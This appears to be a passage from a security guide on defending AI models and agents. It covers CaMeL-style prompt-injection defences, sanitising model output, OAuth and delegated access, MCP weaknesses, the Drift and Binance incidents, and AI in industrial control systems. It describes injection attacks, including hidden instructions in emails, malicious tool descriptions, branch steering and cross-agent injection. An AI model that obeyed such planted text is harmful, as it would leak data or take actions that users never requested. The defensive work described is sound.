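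Most of these patterns protect the choice of actions better than their content. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a colleague. With plan-then-execute, an injection in a calendar entry can change the text of the email but cannot add a second recipient.

Precise requests are also safer. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that injections worked best when the user let outside text determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". A standard attack against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, an older model, succeeded in 87.5% of such cases and in at most 63.9% of cases with more precise requests.

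### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on the data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first credible defence that "doesn't just throw more AI at the problem".

Suppose the water company gave its staff a more capable assistant, and an employee typed, "Send Ms Lind the inspection report she asked for in her last email."

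1. A privileged model sees this request but not the email. It writes a short program:

```
email  = last_email_from("Lind")
wanted = quarantined_model("Which report does this ask for?", email)
report = find_report(wanted)
send_email(to=address_on_file("Lind"), attachment=report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the second line it passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into the variable `wanted`, and the privileged model never sees it.
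3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and its permitted readers. A value that depends on others inherits their restrictions.
4. Before it sends the email, the interpreter applies a policy that the company has written: every recipient must be a permitted reader of the attachment. Lind may read a report on her own house, so the email goes out.

Now suppose that Lind's email contains an injection, and the quarantined model returns the name of a report on a neighbour's house. Lind and the staff may read the email, while the neighbour and the staff may read the report. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for combining such labels, which keeps only the readers that both lists share:

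{Lind, staff} ∩ {neighbour, staff} = {staff}

Lind is not in the result, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee. The dual LLM pattern alone would have sent it, because sending a report to Lind was part of the plan.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and attacks hidden in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on this benchmark and reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own competing system. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences using attacks that adapted to each one. They found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

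Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL with and without its policy checks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table adds up the results for the two models they used and includes only attacked runs that finished.

| | Harmless runs completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checks off | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |
| Policy checks on | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |

Writing the program in advance alone stopped nearly all of these attacks. The policy checks stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The checks would probably matter more against an attacker who knew the design and targeted the data instead of the plan.

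The checks block so many ordinary tasks because those tasks depend on untrusted text. To pay the bill in a file, an agent has to pass an account number from that file to the payment tool, which a strict policy forbids. The benchmark counts the blocked payment as a failure, but a company could ask an employee to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that plans its actions to comply with the policies and asks a person only when a tool call would break one. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The newer agent can also ask the user to vouch for a whole text, so that an email with ten tasks needs one decision instead of ten. However, the user then also vouches for any hidden instructions in the text.

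More capable models lose less performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a set of professional tasks, but only 13.4 points for the two strongest.

### What the guarantee leaves open

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the program, but the text may still be false. Garby and colleagues built a similar agent and found that attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A label showing that an invoice came from outside does not show whether it is forged.

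An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Because the privileged model cannot see the screen, its program needs branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can therefore lead the agent to a malicious website, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. With the defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), an agent completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 under the earlier design.

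Agents that are each protected by CaMeL can still be vulnerable when combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one CaMeL agent include text from a database in a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the request as coming from its user and followed an injection in the text. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the fix. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, but the attacks were not adapted to the models.

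The interpreter and the policies can contain mistakes too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text. Their own interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof that rules out such errors. People still have to write and update the policies. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs, so it can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer without the required approval at the start rather than halfway through.

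### Treating the model's output as untrusted

Because a misled model may generate anything, other software should treat its output like untrusted input from a web form. The defences that web developers already use then apply.

**Database queries.** If the model supplies only a value, such as an account number, a parameterised query is enough. If the model writes the whole query, parameterisation does not help because the command itself is untrusted, so the database has to limit which tables and rows the query can reach.

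**Web pages and emails.** Software should escape special characters so that a browser displays the model's text instead of running it as code. It should also remove images and outside links to prevent leaks like EchoLeak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection can hide stolen data in a reply as invisible characters. A careful reader would miss these characters, but a program can delete them.

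**Command lines.** The software should choose the command from a fixed list and pass the model's text to it as a separate value, never as part of a line that the operating system interprets. The list needs care because commands that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. For example, a misled agent that can find and move files could put confidential ones on a public drive. *Flowsh* (2026) brings CaMeL-style labels to the command line and checks them before each call.

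### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

Some agents have to run code that nobody has reviewed. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files and connections on a list, so malicious code can do little damage outside it, but only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing can also save work by reducing how often an agent asks for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer such requests when its coding agent could act freely inside a sandbox.

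Limits on outgoing traffic stop data theft at the last step, when the data would leave the system. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI made available in 2026, restricts the requests that ChatGPT can send out. Prompt injections can still reach the model and distort its answers, according to OpenAI's help page (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The list of permitted destinations must exclude any service that forwards or stores content for strangers. EchoLeak and the Superhuman leak both went through approved addresses of such services. The email assistant's server needs only three destinations: the gateway to the model provider, the customer database and the queue of drafts.

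### Human approval

People approve too many requests when a system asks too often. In the Anthropic study in which only 13.6% of developers refused a dangerous command, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users in ordinary work approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans they see. Users surely reject some of those plans over quality rather than security, but the rejection rate suggests that they read them.

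Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But the check is itself a learned component, and even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of the attacks that the testing company Apollo Research built against it. It can therefore supplement fixed rules but should not replace them.

More evidence points to fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, often because users had switched the requests off. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects.

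*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also points out that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs. An employee who sees a phone number in a draft cannot tell whose it is. Ordinary software has a record of which account the number came from and can display the name.

### The redesigned email assistant

The water company does not need CaMeL for its customer email. CaMeL's privileged model writes a new program for each request, but every customer email goes through the same steps, so a developer can program them once:

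1. The mail server checks that the sender's address is genuine, and software looks for an account with that address. If there is none, the model receives no account data.
2. The model reads the email and picks a topic from a fixed list, such as "bill" or "moving house".
3. Software fetches the fields for that topic from the sender's own account. No topic includes fields with free text, such as the directions to the meter.
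4. The model drafts a reply from the email and these fields. It has no tools.
5. Software removes images, invisible characters and all links except those to the company's website. It addresses the draft to the sender.
6. An employee sees the draft as plain text, next to the name of the account holder, and decides whether to send it.

The attack on the former partner now fails at step 3, whatever the model generates, because the software opens the attacker's own account. However, if a fifth of the 600 daily emails come from unregistered addresses, employees have to look up the account themselves for up to 120 emails a day. A son who writes on behalf of his mother, for example, will wait longer for an answer.

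Several attacks remain:

| Attack | What can still happen | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A thief writes from a customer's mailbox | The reply reveals that customer's data | A second identity check before sensitive data goes out |
| A former partner's address is still on the account | The reply reveals data about the person who lives there now | Asking customers to confirm their contact details |
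| Hidden text asks for a refund | The draft promises one | Software that highlights amounts and promises for the employee |
| A customer forwards a scam and asks whether it is real | The draft confirms it or repeats the scammer's phone number | Software that flags phone numbers other than the company's |
| Hidden text leads the model to pick the wrong topic | The draft uses the wrong fields from the sender's own account | The employee's review |

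The company could further reduce the risk of false promises with context minimisation. For routine questions, the model would draft the reply from the topic and the account fields alone, without the email. Hidden text in the email could then influence only the choice of topic, but the replies would be less specific.

The requirement for other customers' data can now be much stricter than one that relies on the model's resistance:

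- *Asset:* the account data of every customer other than the sender.
- *Threat:* an injection succeeds completely, and the model generates any text the attacker wants.
- *Measure:* software chooses the account from the checked sender address, cleans the draft and sets the recipient. The assistant's server can connect only to its three permitted destinations.
- *Evidence:* a tester replaces the language model with a program that returns hostile text, including other customers' account numbers, outside links, images and invisible characters. Over 500 test emails, the database log must show requests only for the senders' own accounts, and every draft must be free of the forbidden content. The tester also tries to connect from the server to an outside address, which must fail.

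This test does not involve the language model, so its result remains valid when the provider replaces the model. The company has to repeat the test only when the surrounding software or its configuration changes.

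## Accounts, permissions and connections to other software

The customer database opens a record only for programs with permission to read it, so the email assistant has to prove its identity. An intruder who obtains the same proof gets the same access. The email assistant connects to only one database, so harder cases need a second example, a staff assistant that the company gives its employees. This AI agent searches internal documents and opens work orders for repairs.

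### Service accounts and short-lived credentials

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The program proves its identity with a credential, traditionally a password or key that an administrator stores in a configuration file. Anyone who copies the credential can use it, often for years. An attacker used a master key 136 days after LiteLLM published it by mistake.

Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from stolen keys. The platform that runs the program signs a statement identifying the program and the server it runs on. The program sends this statement to an issuer, which checks the signature and returns a token valid for perhaps 15 minutes. Because no permanent key is stored in a file, a leaked configuration file is of little use to a thief. An intruder who controls the running program can still request new tokens.

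The email assistant's software looks up only the sender's account, but its database login can read all of them. The company could narrow this access by having an issuer on another server wait until the mail server confirms that a customer has written, then issue a token that opens that customer's account for five minutes. The company receives about 480 emails a day from registered addresses, so an intruder on the assistant's server would typically find fewer than two valid tokens at a time. An intruder who went unnoticed for a day could still read up to 480 accounts, but not the whole database.

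### Delegated access with OAuth

The staff assistant serves people with different rights, so a single service account suits it badly. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give a program limited access without revealing a password. Suppose an employee named Berg connects the assistant to the document store:

1. The assistant's software sends Berg's browser to the company's authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
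2. Berg logs in there and approves the list.
3. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token. It often gets a refresh token too.
4. The software attaches the access token to each request. The document store checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, which scopes it covers and whether it is meant for this store.
5. When the access token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get another one.

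Most such tokens work for whoever holds them, but a company can tie a token to a private key that stays with the software, so that a thief needs both. The refresh token needs the most protection, because a thief who has it can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes it.

### As itself, as the user or for the user

When Berg asks the staff assistant to open a work order, the assistant can act in three ways, which give it different rights and leave different records.

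| The assistant acts | Credential | Rights | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| As itself | Its service account | The same for every employee | The assistant |
| As the user | Berg's own password or login session | Everything Berg may do | Berg |
| For the user | A delegated token | What Berg may do and has also allowed the assistant to do | Both, if the receiving system records both |

An assistant that uses its own account instead of the user's can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If its service account can read personnel files, any employee may be able to get them by asking the assistant. The log will then record that the assistant opened a file, but not who requested it.

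Letting the assistant act as the user prevents this, but gives it rights it does not need, such as Berg's right to approve invoices. The company also cannot tell from the log whether Berg or the assistant was responsible if an urgent repair is cancelled under Berg's name.

Acting for the user is usually the best choice. If Berg has allowed the assistant only to read documents and open work orders, it cannot approve invoices. But scopes are often coarse, and "read documents" may cover everything Berg can open. An attacker could still misuse that access through an injection, so the company also needs the limits on tools and outgoing traffic from the previous section.

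Some programs have to work when no user is present. They need a service account or a delegated connection that stays valid for months.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens for these connections, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. They also stole refresh tokens (Paganini, 2025, *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*), so short-lived access tokens alone would not have kept them out.

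From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. The theft affected up to 700 Salesloft customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*. On August 9 the attackers also read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. The Stack's *Google says Salesloft Drift compromised Workspace accounts* (2025) quotes Google as saying that they looked for passwords and for access keys to other cloud services. Any they found could have given them access to systems never connected to Drift.

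Salesloft disclosed "a security issue" on August 20 and asked customers to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft did not mention that anyone had stolen the tokens. Google issued a public warning six days later. The security company Wiz, in *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift.

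Google found no flaw in Salesforce, which had received valid tokens, and the attackers did not need to mislead the chatbot. A company in the same position as Salesloft's customers could reduce the damage by granting narrow scopes, keeping passwords out of support records and accepting a supplier's tokens only from that supplier's servers. It also needs a list of its connections so that it can revoke the right tokens the same day.

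### Searching documents without revealing them

The company's documents do not all fit into the model's input, so the staff assistant's software splits them into passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and stores the passages and their lists in an index. When Berg asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and adds those passages to the model's input.

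The program that builds the index needs an account that can read all the documents. If the program copies the text without the permissions, any employee can retrieve any passage through the search. Berg could ask about planned dismissals and get an answer from a personnel file that he isn't allowed to open in the document store. Instructing the model to keep personnel files confidential is a weak defence, because the text is already in its input. The software has to remove passages the user isn't allowed to read before they reach the model.

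The system can filter passages by the user's permissions before or after the search. In the first case, it stores the list of permitted readers with each passage and searches only the passages the user may read. In the second, it searches the whole index, then checks the permissions for each result in the document store and drops the results the user may not read.

Filtering search results by permission after retrieval works badly for people with few access rights. Suppose the index has 100,000 passages and a contractor may read 2,000 of them. If permissions are unrelated to the topic, each of the ten best matches has a 2% chance of being allowed, and the contractor gets no results 82% of the time. The software would have to fetch about 500 passages to return ten.

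| | Filter before the search | Filter after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Results for someone with few rights | As many as for anyone else, if enough passages match | Often few or none |
| Permissions used | A copy in the index, possibly out of date | The current ones in the document store |
| Extra work | Updating the index whenever permissions change | One check for each passage found |
| Possible leak | Documents the user has recently lost access to | The existence of hidden documents, if the software reports how many it removed |

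The company can combine the two. If it copies permissions into the index at 2 a.m. and Berg loses access to a folder at 9 a.m., the first filter still lets him read that folder for 17 hours. Checking the ten retrieved passages against current permissions closes this gap with little extra work. Stored answers also need permission checks, because an answer prepared for a manager may contain facts that Berg is not allowed to see.

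Neither filter corrects permissions that were wrong from the start. For example, someone may have shared a folder of salaries with the whole company years ago, and it went unnoticed because nobody looked there. The assistant makes such a folder easy to find, so the company should review widely shared folders before switching on the search.

### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common format, developers would have to write a separate connection for every combination of assistant and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, provides one. In MCP, the application that Berg uses is the host. It contains a client for each server, and a server is a program that offers tools. A work order could come about like this:

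1. The client asks the work-order server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs.
2. The host adds the descriptions to the model's input.
3. Berg reports a leaking valve, and the model generates a tool call with the tool's name and the valve's number.
4. The client sends the call to the server with an access token.
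5. The server checks the token, opens the work order and returns its number, which the host adds to the model's input.

In earlier versions of MCP, the client and server opened a session. The version of July 28, 2026 removes the session and the opening handshake, according to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate*, a post on the project's blog. The protocol therefore no longer has a session ID for an attacker to steal, although an application can still create its own. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* (2026) points out that the new version is the first to break compatibility with older software. Old and new rules will probably coexist for some time as a result.

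#### Authorisation

MCP uses OAuth to control access to servers over a network. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a guide to the current version from a company that sells login software, describes three roles. The MCP client is the program that requests access, the MCP server is the system it requests access to, and a separate authorisation server handles the user's login and issues the tokens. Each token is short-lived and valid for only one MCP server, so the document server could not misuse Berg's token to access the work-order server.

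These rules do not cover every connection. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), part of the previous version, made authorisation optional. It also exempted servers that run on the user's computer. These servers get their credentials from their environment, such as settings that the host passes to them. Malware on that computer may be able to read the same settings.

Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment can involve several servers, services and organisations. The client's token covers only the step from client to server, so the server needs separate access to the work-order database. If it uses one service account with full rights for all employees, it can be a confused deputy even though every MCP token is correct. MCP forbids the server to forward the client's token to the database, but the server can request a second delegated token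 valid only for the database.

#### Known weaknesses

**Misleading tool descriptions.** The model reads a tool's description before anyone uses the tool, so a malicious description works as a prompt injection. Suppose the company adds a weather server whose description states that every work order must also go to the weather tool. The model may then copy work orders to the weather server, although Berg never asked about the weather. A server can also replace a harmless description with a malicious one after the company's review. The host should therefore store a hash of each approved description and disable the tool if the description changes. This check doesn't help if the reviewer approves a malicious description.

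A token that is valid for only one server can still grant too many permissions on it. Developers tend to request every scope at the start because a missing scope would interrupt the user later. If the staff assistant's token allows it to delete work orders, a prompt injection can make it delete them, even if no employee ever uses this function. The company can start with read-only scopes and have the assistant request others when a task needs them.

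**Unvetted servers.** Anyone can publish an MCP server. A server on an employee's computer runs as ordinary software and can usually read the employee's files, while a remote server receives whatever the model sends it. Even previewing a server's tools can be dangerous, as it was in the LiteLLM gateway, because the host may have to start a local server to list them. The company should treat MCP servers like other outside packages, installing pinned versions from an internal store and waiting for a set period before updating them.

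### The Binance theft of October 2026

Binance says the attack that cost it about $6.3 billion began in June, when an engineer on its wallet team downloaded a tampered installer. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, they sent a coding test that contained malware, and the engineer downloaded it to a work computer.

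On October 20 the attackers used this computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of two wallet engineers. On one of those computers they found a token that could deploy containers (packaged programs that run on a server), according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Workbrew, a company that sells controls for software installation, adds in its post *New age (cost) of endpoint supply chain security* (2026) that one of the two was the engineer whose computer Binance had replaced in June.

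Nine days later, the attackers ran a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then took other currencies. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, from the day after the theft, reports no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The signing service accepted the attackers' requests, so they did not need the keys.

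US agencies blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor for the theft, Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denied it, according to Constantin. By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and none required an AI model. Segal calls the Binance hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

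In the earlier Drift theft, attackers also exploited an AI product's access, but they used its tokens and did not need the chatbot. The Cline attack probably worked through the victim's AI agent, though it did little damage. Segal's claim therefore holds for large incidents, as far as is publicly known. It is less clear how much the AI mattered, because Binance has not explained how the attackers misused its tools. If a tool used its own administrator rights on many computers, it may have been a confused deputy, and an ordinary remote-management program with the same rights could have been just as useful to the attackers. If the attackers got past the tool's restrictions by misleading its model, the case would be more novel.

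Some defences would help in either case. An internal tool that acts with the user's permissions cannot open a colleague's computer unless the user is allowed to. A deployment token that expires within minutes is less likely to still work when a thief finds it. A signing service can limit how much money leaves per hour, whoever requests the transfer. Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and the affected wallet system, and disabled the credentials involved.

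Segal also points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to a job search. Companies can promise in advance not to punish engineers who make such reports.

### Official advice on agents and their identities

Both thefts succeeded because systems accepted valid credentials from the wrong people. Zero trust is a design approach that checks every request separately, even if it comes from inside the company's network or from a program that passed an earlier check. The German security agency BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI applied it to language models in a joint paper from August 2025, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (Privacy Daily, *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design*, 2025). According to ANSSI's summary, the paper's recommendations include limiting the system's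 access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

The first recommendation is least privilege, which ETSI also requires of AI systems that connect to others. The second is harder to meet because nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights. For the staff assistant, logging every retrieved passage and tool call would at least show what the model received and requested. The third depends on giving people few enough decisions that they read each one.

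Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents on May 1, 2026. The guidance recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. The guidance itself, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also recommends considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. The redesigned email assistant fits this advice because ordinary software took over the steps that did not need a model.

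The US has no finished standard for agent identity yet. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked the public which problems are new with agents, which existing standards apply, and how to identify, authorise and audit agents. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means proving who did something so that the person or program cannot later deny it. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk on November 10 about the feedback and NIST's next steps.

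The water company does not have to wait for NIST, because OAuth and the permissions in its document store already cover most of what the staff assistant needs:

- *Asset:* documents and work orders that the employee using the staff assistant may not open or change.
- *Threat:* an employee or a hidden instruction makes the assistant request them, a thief steals a token, or an MCP server changes its tool descriptions.
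- *Measure:* the assistant acts for the logged-in employee, with tokens that expire after 15 minutes and are valid for one server. The search filters by permission first, and the software checks each result with the document store before the model receives it. The host connects only to approved servers and disables any tool whose description has changed.
- *Evidence:* a tester creates 50 documents that only one test account may open, each with its own code word, and asks for all of them from a second account. No code word may appear in the log of the model's input. The tester then withdraws the first account's access and repeats the search from that account a minute later, with the same result. The servers must refuse an expired token and a token meant for another server, and the host must disable a tool after the tester changes one word of its description.

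## AI in industrial control systems

In operational technology (OT), safety and availability come before confidentiality. When the staff assistant's servers refuse an expired token, they at worst delay an employee, but if a pump controller refused an operator's expired login after a water main burst, part of the city could lose its water. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from five US departments and agencies, treats emergency access as non-negotiable. It generally prefers digital signatures to encryption inside control networks, because unencrypted messages still get through when a certificate expires.

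OT equipment also lasts for decades, sometimes longer than its maker supports it. Many older devices accept commands from anyone who can connect to them, and an ordinary security scan can knock them offline. Updates usually wait for a planned shutdown. Until then, operators restrict connections to the vulnerable equipment and watch its traffic more closely. Infrequent updates are a problem for AI models that need regular retraining. The water company retrains its pump model every three months, but a controller may have only one maintenance window a year, so a model running on it could fall three versions behind.

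### The Purdue model

The Purdue model sorts plant and office systems into levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and partner agencies, 2025) uses these levels to describe where companies use AI.

| Level | At the water company | Typical AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pumps, valves, vibration sensors | Source of training data |
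| 1: local controllers | The controller that starts and stops a pump | Small pretrained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens at a pumping station | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The archive of readings from all stations | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, work orders | Language models, agents, analysis of exported plant data |

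Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The pump model does a level 3 job, and the email assistant belongs to the business network. Because language models can make up plausible answers, the agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

A component's level does not show how much damage it can do. An agent in the office network that can change pump speeds is more dangerous than a fault detector at level 2 that only raises alarms. The company should therefore also record the lowest level at which each component can change something. For the pump model, this is level 4, because it reads data from level 0 but only opens work orders at level 4.

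### What the nine agencies recommend

The joint guidance, which is voluntary, advises operators to check first whether an established method would be enough. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) summarises this as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. For the pumps, the model has to perform better than the fixed vibration limit.

Plant data needs protection even when it seems unimportant. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for years. Sensor readings normally lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain patterns from them. An attacker would learn little from one pump's vibration readings but could use a central archive of pressures and flows to identify the stations a city depends on most.

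Some controllers now come with built-in AI, so an operator could acquire an AI component just by replacing an old device. CISA's joint guidance therefore recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features, state where the models run and report signs that a model can give improper advice. The operator should control whether the vendor may train on the operator's data and be able to switch AI features off. The operator should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

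The agencies prefer a push design for data leaving the control network, in which systems inside send readings out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. A data diode enforces this one-way flow in hardware, for example with an optical fibre that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Because the receiver cannot confirm receipt, the sender has to number its messages so that the receiver can detect gaps. A one-way link is enough for the pump model as long as the model only gives advice.

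The guidance also advises against letting AI control equipment without a human in the loop, because a fault can escalate before anyone notices. But operators who rely on a model may lose the skills they need when it fails. Training should therefore include checking the model against other evidence, such as readings from a handheld vibration meter or the sound of a pump.

A model can also drift, becoming less accurate as the plant changes. One suggested check is for statistical outliers in its output. The pump model raises about six alarms a week. If alarms arise independently, a week with none would occur by chance only about once in six years, and a week with 14 or more about once in seven years. Either should prompt an investigation. If the model's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual operation, and staff need to know how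 to bypass the model.

### Zones and conduits for a model

IEC 62443, the main family of standards for industrial security, divides a plant into zones of equipment with the same security needs, linked by controlled connections called conduits. The company gives each zone a target level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources), and chooses controls to match. Zones fit well with zero trust, which means checking every request separately. The International Society of Automation published a paper in 2024 on reaching zero trust goals through IEC 62443, according to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*.

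The pump model needs at least two zones of its own because the training server downloads packages and reads contractors' records, and the server that computes the scores doesn't need to do either.

| Conduit | What may pass | What the conduit cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping station → scoring server | Numbered readings, outward only | Whether a plausible reading is true |
| Training server → scoring server | A model file with an approved hash | Whether the model contains a backdoor |
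| Scoring server → maintenance software | A pump number and a score | Whether the score is right |

The middle row shows a weakness specific to learned components. A firewall can keep contractors from connecting to a pump controller, but the contractors still influence how the controller behaves if the company trains a model on their records and installs it there. The company should therefore trust a model no more than the least trusted source of its training data, even if the model runs in a strictly controlled zone.

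Devices that prevent accidents need a separate zone, so that an intruder who takes over the controls cannot also disable the protection. CISA's zero trust guide recommends this, as well as separate account directories for the office and the plant. Remote access should pass through a single hardened computer, called a jump host, that requires a second login factor.

### Why safety standards resist learned components

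Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on the correct operation of a system, such as a switch that stops a pump before a pipe bursts. The basic standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A function that rarely has to act must fail in fewer than one in ten cases for SIL 1 and fewer than one in 100 for SIL 2, and each further level is ten times stricter. The pump model misses one failure in ten, so it would fall just short of the lowest grade.

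Even a much better model would be hard to certify by testing. As with the assistant's emails, showing an error rate below 1% would take about 300 cases without an error, and 300 pump failures take nearly three years to occur. The operator could instead replay recorded failures to each new model, but it would have to keep those records out of the training data, and it has few to spare.

Conventional software has the same difficulty, so safety standards rely heavily on the development process, in which engineers write a specification, trace each requirement to a piece of code, and review and test that code. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), a full reprint of an ISO/IEC technical report, examines which of these methods work for AI, which some safety standards forbid altogether. Most of the methods suit the software libraries beneath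 a model, but they are harder to apply to the model itself because nobody can fully specify a task such as "detect all pedestrians".

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. A linear pump model might qualify for class I if engineers could verify its 200 weights. A large neural network would more likely belong to class II or III.

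A new edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. Voting on its first part closed on November 13, 2026, according to the entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. An earlier draft, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, covers class I software, class II software only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and for class III only the hardware that runs the software. According to BSI, TS 22440 deals with AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a design tool. Its collection of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 also requires engineers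 to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves protection against them to IEC 62443.

### A simple monitor that can override the model

The usual workaround is to certify something simpler than the model, a small, verified monitor placed between the model and the equipment. The monitor either switches to a backup controller when it detects abnormal behavior or limits the model's commands to a safe range, a design known as a safety cage.

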